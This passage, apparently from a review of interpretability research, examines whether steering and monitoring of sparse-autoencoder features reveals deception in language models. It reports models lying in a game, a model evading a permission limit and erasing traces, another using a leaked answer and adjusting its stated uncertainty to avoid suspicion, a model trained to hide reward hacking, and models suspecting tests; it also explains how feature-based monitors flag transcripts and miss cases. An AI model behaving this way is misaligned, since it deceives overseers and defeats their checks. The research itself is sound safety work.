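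Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on Sonnet's knowledge scores. Beyond that range, the scores fell sharply for all 29 features. The study did not cover the features in the May paper's deception experiments, but its range is a useful guide to them. The assistant and inner-conflict results are well inside that range, and the secrecy result is at its edge. The scam email at 10× and the hatred feature at 20× are outside it, so those outputs may partly reflect a damaged model.

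Some effects matched the labels. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. Other effects were harder to predict:

- The feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10%, although its label might suggest the opposite. It also raised the age bias score by 13%.
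- The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.
- A feature for multiple perspectives, at a setting of 5, lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%.

In May, Templeton's team had listed as a possible problem that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but said they had seen no evidence of it. By October, Anthropic had found some evidence in a new study. The researchers explained that they had identified features by the texts that activate them, and that there is "no inherent reason" why those texts should reveal what a feature does to the output. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which a label "names an activation regime rather than a causal axis", meaning that it describes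 when the feature is active, not what happens when someone changes it.

The October figures are rough because the team drew only ten answers per question, used multiple-choice tests and examined 29 features out of millions. They also noted that their method steered the user's question as well as the answer, so the intervention may have changed how Sonnet interpreted the question. The same applies to the May experiments, where clamping acted on every token. Setting the secrecy feature to 5× may have led Sonnet to interpret a harmless request as one that calls for secrecy.

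### Turning deception features down in a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether turning down features labelled as deception makes a model more honest, as it should if labels are a good guide to effects. The test used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, and a game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler, with snails and slugs in place of the political factions. A prewritten transcript puts the model in round six as the secret leader of the slugs, who win immediately if the other players elect their leader. Two players demand to know whether the model is a snail or a slug. The rules forbid lying, but the winner can pardon it.

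Using an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire, the team selected more than 100 features by hand. Many had labels about deception, lying or scheming, and others concerned identity or reporting. The team adjusted them on a scale from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1, the maximum. This scale differs from the multiples used for Sonnet.

Llama kept falsely claiming to be a snail whether the team turned the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way up or all the way down. No feature with a deception label produced an honest answer when turned all the way down. Turning down a feature for bananas did prevent mentions of bananas, so the controls worked for at least some concepts.

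The paper's appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but made the model much less coherent. Raising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. A feature for people falling for tricks could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Changing identity features often reduced the output to repeated fragments such as "I am" and "Who is".

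One possible reason for the failure is that setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, because *v* and $a_i$ are both zero. In a separate test with Google's Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most features labelled as deception stayed inactive while the model lied in the game, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. If the same was true of Llama, and if −1 means zero and not a negative value, the team was often switching off features that were already inactive.

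The study is a pilot with too few trials for statistical conclusions. Its prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lie was close to following instructions and is weak evidence about whether Llama would deceive anyone unprompted. The failure is still a useful counterexample to the Sonnet results. A team that relied on labels to find an "honesty control" would not have found a dependable one.

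The same researchers had more success when they ignored feature labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its average feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups separated fairly clearly. In a smaller Llama model, the features that differed most had labels about quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. None of those labels is about deception, and the differences may reflect the wording of the prompts more than dishonesty.

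### Choosing features by their effect

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (July 2026), Lim, Leow and Chia selected features partly by their effects in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses sparse features to imitate the calculation that part of a layer performs, rather than to copy the layer's activity. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones.

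Each of the study's 100 prompts contained a random string, an instruction to keep it hidden and a user's request for it. The team counted an answer as deceptive if it withheld the string. Starting from words such as "hidden", they traced connected features and noted those related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature only if steering it flipped an answer. The resulting list has 112 entries, including a few duplicates, and one feature appears under three labels.

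Their steering scales a feature's existing activation. With a strength of 5, an activation of *x* becomes 6*x* when steered up or −4*x* when steered down. In the invented example, a feature at 0.5 would go to 3 or −2, a much smaller change than clamping it to 40. An inactive feature would stay at zero.

The team steered the ten features that occurred most often. Pushing them down made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it, and pushing them up made it withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. Both effects were significantly stronger than those for 100 groups of ten other features from the list. Two features, for obscuring information and for secrets, produced much of this effect. Pushing that pair down reversed 100% of the withheld answers, compared with an average of 45.8% for 28 other pairs. Pushing it up reversed 17.3% of the revealed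 answers, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs.

However, turning the ten features up also made the model reveal the string in 50% of the cases where it had been withholding it. So even features that had passed a test of their effect often moved the answer the wrong way, much as more "conflict" made Sonnet more honest. Lim and colleagues concluded that turning such features down is more reliable than turning them up. To support that conclusion, they also needed to steer features unrelated to secrecy by the same amount. The study lacks this control, so general disruption might explain some of the revealed strings. The study also describes only one set of prompts, so the team seems to have chosen and tested the features on the same examples.

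"Deception" is also a poor description of the behaviour, because a model that answers "I can't share that" is withholding information as instructed, without lying. Suppressing features for "secret" and "hidden" may only have stopped Qwen from registering the instruction to keep the string private.

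## Whether such features reveal what a model tends to do

Steering can show that a feature affects what a model writes, but not how the model behaves when nobody intervenes. Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can know about lies, or be able to tell them, without being a liar. A model that can summarise *Othello* knows about lies, and a model that writes a convincing lie on request can lie. It has a disposition to lie only if it tends to lie in ordinary use. Almost every large language model knows about lies and can write them, so neither fact is much evidence about whether a particular model is dishonest.

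Templeton's team wrote that the mere existence of the safety-related features they found should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought it was more interesting to ask when the features activate, and wanted to look at jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), questions about Claude's goals, and models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They also thought that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to trace how these features combine with others to produce an output.

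### What would count as evidence

A feature is good evidence of a disposition if it is active when the model misbehaves without steering, is inactive in similar but innocent cases, and helps to cause the misbehaviour. Suppose a coding model deletes a file by mistake and then hides the deletion. A concealment feature would be informative if it were active while the model hid the deletion but not during ordinary file tidying, and if switching it off made the model more likely to report the mistake. The comparison checks that the feature doesn't simply respond to deleted files, and switching it off tests whether it influences the model's behaviour. These tests would explain only one incident. To show a tendency, researchers would also need to know how often such incidents happen.

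When misbehaviour is rare, a feature must be active in only a very small share of innocent cases for most of its alarms to be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active in 90% of sessions with a cover-up and 1% of sessions without one, and that one session in 10,000 contains a cover-up. In a million sessions, the feature would flag 90 of the 100 cover-ups and 9,999 innocent sessions, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

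The Sonnet results fall well short of this standard. The self-question test recorded natural activations, but Sonnet was not misbehaving at the time. The clamping experiments caused misbehaviour by artificially setting feature activations.

### The assistant as a character

One theory gives a reason to expect features learned from stories to affect how an assistant behaves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs and aims. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. Lindsey and Olah also co-wrote the Sonnet paper.

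The 2024 features have been cited as evidence that the model represents the Assistant with the same concepts it uses for other characters. Features for secrecy, sycophancy and sarcasm are active on text about people with those traits, and steering with them brings out the same traits in the Assistant. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active in Claude's own chats. These findings support that view, but they do not show which traits the Assistant has in ordinary use.

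Another study that Marks and colleagues cite comes closer to showing a disposition. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature was more active in these versions even without steering. Steering it up amplified the misbehaviour and steering it down suppressed it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

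Someone could easily mistake a goal that a model took from fiction for one it actually has, as an experiment by Marks and colleagues shows. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with words about not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued that the goal was "making paperclips", then gave the user an ordinary answer. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model chose a secret that would suit a fictional AI. They had also supplied the premise that Claude had a secret goal, much as clamping a feature supplies a concept.

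Ideas that a model picks up from fiction can still affect its behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the initial training data made the finished assistant behave worse. A feature for dangerous AI could therefore reflect either a harmless literary association or a role that the model is starting to play.

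Marks and colleagues also mention a "streetlight effect". Features that a model reuses from its initial training may be easier to interpret than ones it learns in post-training, in which case researchers would find too much evidence for their theory.

The Assistant may not be the only source of goal-directed behaviour. On one view, the underlying model has alien goals of its own, which the Assistant persona hides. On the opposite view, the model only simulates characters, and all the goals belong to them. Between these views, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to keep users engaged, even if no single character had that aim. Features describing the Assistant's personality could then look harmless even if something else in the model was causing a problem.

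One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can extend beyond its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a simple probability problem and tails to a request for help with mass poisoning. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the version without post-training usually gave heads a probability near 50%. The researchers don't think this and their other observations give much evidence for one view over another.

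### Roles and story characters

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the Assistant remains when a model speaks as someone else. They gave 42,500 prompts to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google chat model. It answered some as itself and others as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and for the rest it wrote a story. The team recorded SAE features at three layers, mostly on the tokens between the user's turn and the reply. They kept the 108 to 225 features per layer that were often active, differed between the settings and had a clear effect when steered.

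A few of these features made other speakers behave like the Assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning that they were language models. Many stayed active during role-play. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role. Another, which represents being an artificial language model, was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the role. In stories, nearly all the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. The team concluded that the model adds a role to a core of Assistant features, and that story characters lack this core. They confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

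This complicates the comparison between the Assistant and a character in a story. If it holds more widely, it would also help with monitoring, because a safety team needs to distinguish an assistant that is scheming from one that is writing about a schemer.

However, the study's design makes this result more likely. The Assistant and the roles answered largely the same emotional messages from users, while the story prompts contained no distressed user to comfort. The team also discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, which would have removed much of what the Assistant and story characters share before the comparison.

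The study's best evidence about a tendency concerns unprompted theatrical replies, a milder behaviour than deception. Danilov and colleagues found two features that were active in most role-play and in the stories that users requested, but in only 7.7% and 4.3% of ordinary Assistant samples. The rarer feature was active in 23% of samples for one kind of message expressing stress and 16.2% for one expressing anger. In such cases, Gemma sometimes replied theatrically, with stage directions, without being asked to play a role. Steering against these features moved the examples back towards Gemma's usual manner. The team therefore had natural activations, a comparison with ordinary replies and a causal test for the same behaviour.

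### Cover-ups without steering

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies feature analysis to misbehaviour that occurred without steering. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 to selected partners only, for defensive cybersecurity work. The features came from a new SAE, so they are not the ones found in Sonnet.

During post-training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and checked features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. A system based on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups that remained. The later filtering is essential because about one ordinary transcript in a hundred would trigger any given feature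 at that threshold.

In a few rare cases, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. Anthropic has not seen this in the final version and describes two examples:

- The model got round a limit on its permissions and arranged for the traces to disappear. It gave a technically plausible, harmless reason for the clean-up, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active.
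- The model wrote a search that was too broad and came across an answer it was not supposed to see. No concerning feature was active as it wrote the search, which suggests a genuine accident. Features for cheating and privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation were active as the model used the answer and adjusted its stated uncertainty to look less suspicious.

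The second example includes an innocent comparison from the same model on the same task, which makes it better evidence than a list of alarming features. But it is a single case that Anthropic examined after learning what had happened. The model also wrote in its reasoning that its answer should not look implausibly precise, so a reader could have spotted the concealment without features. The features add more in the permissions case, where the written explanation was innocent. Anthropic describes no steering experiment for either cover-up, so it is unclear whether the features helped cause them.

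Other examples show why a suspicious label is not enough to establish bad intent. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active when a bug left the model without a tool to delete some files and it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. In another session, features for evasion and secrecy were active while the model worked around a safety block. A separate tool, which describes internal activity in words, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

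After Mythos Preview, Anthropic used such analyses again in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. It reported that the model still sometimes took reckless actions for users, and that the analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". The Mythos Preview examples support a modest reading of "aware", in which the model represents an action as risky or against the rules.

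### Features that both prompt and prevent an action

In one session, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Steering the feature down made the model less likely to search, and it continued the task by ordinary means. Steering it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common, while a larger one led to refusals.

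Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the action and a sense that it is bad. A simple formula, which is not Anthropic's, shows how these could combine:

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{idea})\times\big(1-P(\text{refusal, given the idea})\big)$$

As an invented example, suppose the model normally thinks of the action half the time and refuses in 10% of those cases, so it acts 45% of the time. If a moderate increase raises these figures to 80% and 20%, it acts 64% of the time. If a large increase raises both to 95%, it acts about 5% of the time. In support of this explanation, Anthropic found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, such as disgust and rage, although the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

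Templeton's team warned in 2024 about this kind of divergence between a feature's activation and its effect. Here it appears in misbehaviour that began without steering. An active "unsafe code" feature might be part of the model's plan, part of what restrains the model, or both.

Anthropic's strongest combination of observational and causal evidence came from its work on emotions. The researchers took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut them off just before that point and let the model continue. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common, an effect that a search for features with sinister labels would probably have missed. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as caution had the opposite effect. Without steering, the model's activity was also more positive in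 emotion and less careful before a destructive action than before it stopped to think in similar transcripts. Anthropic derived the emotion directions from stories about characters who felt those emotions, and the trait directions from prompts that gave the model different personalities, rather than from an SAE.

Anthropic also compared Mythos before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had declined modestly. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and the change in its activation. Marks and colleagues point out that features usually keep similar meanings through post-training. But their effects can change, so a steering result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

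### Can features detect lies?

A combination of features might reveal deception even though a single feature may be ambiguous. A common approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses labelled examples to learn to detect something in a model's internal activity. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes that used Gemma 2 27B's ordinary activity with probes that used SAE features from the same layer. They trained both types on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie.

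The table shows the results for a standard linear probe. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of lie | Ordinary activity | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
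| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The features gave no clear advantage, and neither probe was reliable on new kinds of lie. On denials of hazardous knowledge, both tended to rate the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored between 0.61 and 0.92, although they were applied to the model's activity after a follow-up question about deception. The model's activity therefore seems to contain information about lying, but in a form that varies with the kind of lie. This is consistent with *The Secret Agenda*, which found no dependable honesty control. Moustafa and colleagues tested SAE features at only one layer and ran no significance tests, so the small differences between the columns mean little.

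### Describing internal activity in words

A newer method replaces the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they are studying. One copy, *V*, turns an activity vector **h** into text *z*, and the other, *R*, tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone:

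$$z = V(\mathbf{h}), \qquad \text{loss} = |\mathbf{h}-R(z)|^2$$

Like an SAE, this type of tool aims to produce an accurate copy, but it has to pass the information through language. The descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance. They can express relations that a set of labels leaves out, such as whether the model represents a workaround as permitted. A tool of this type described the Mythos Preview workaround.

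The descriptions often contain false details because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text the model was reading, but they had no correct answers for checking claims about what it was thinking. The descriptions did generally agree well with SAE features.

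In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis with SAE features indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

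The team also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigated this model with different sets of tools, and those given the written descriptions could identify the hidden motive even without access to the training data. SAE features did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The result depended on which layer the descriptions came from, since those from a later layer mentioned the habits but not the motive.

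The descriptions are also evidence about whether safety tests measure ordinary behaviour. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never said so. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to this suspicion in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.
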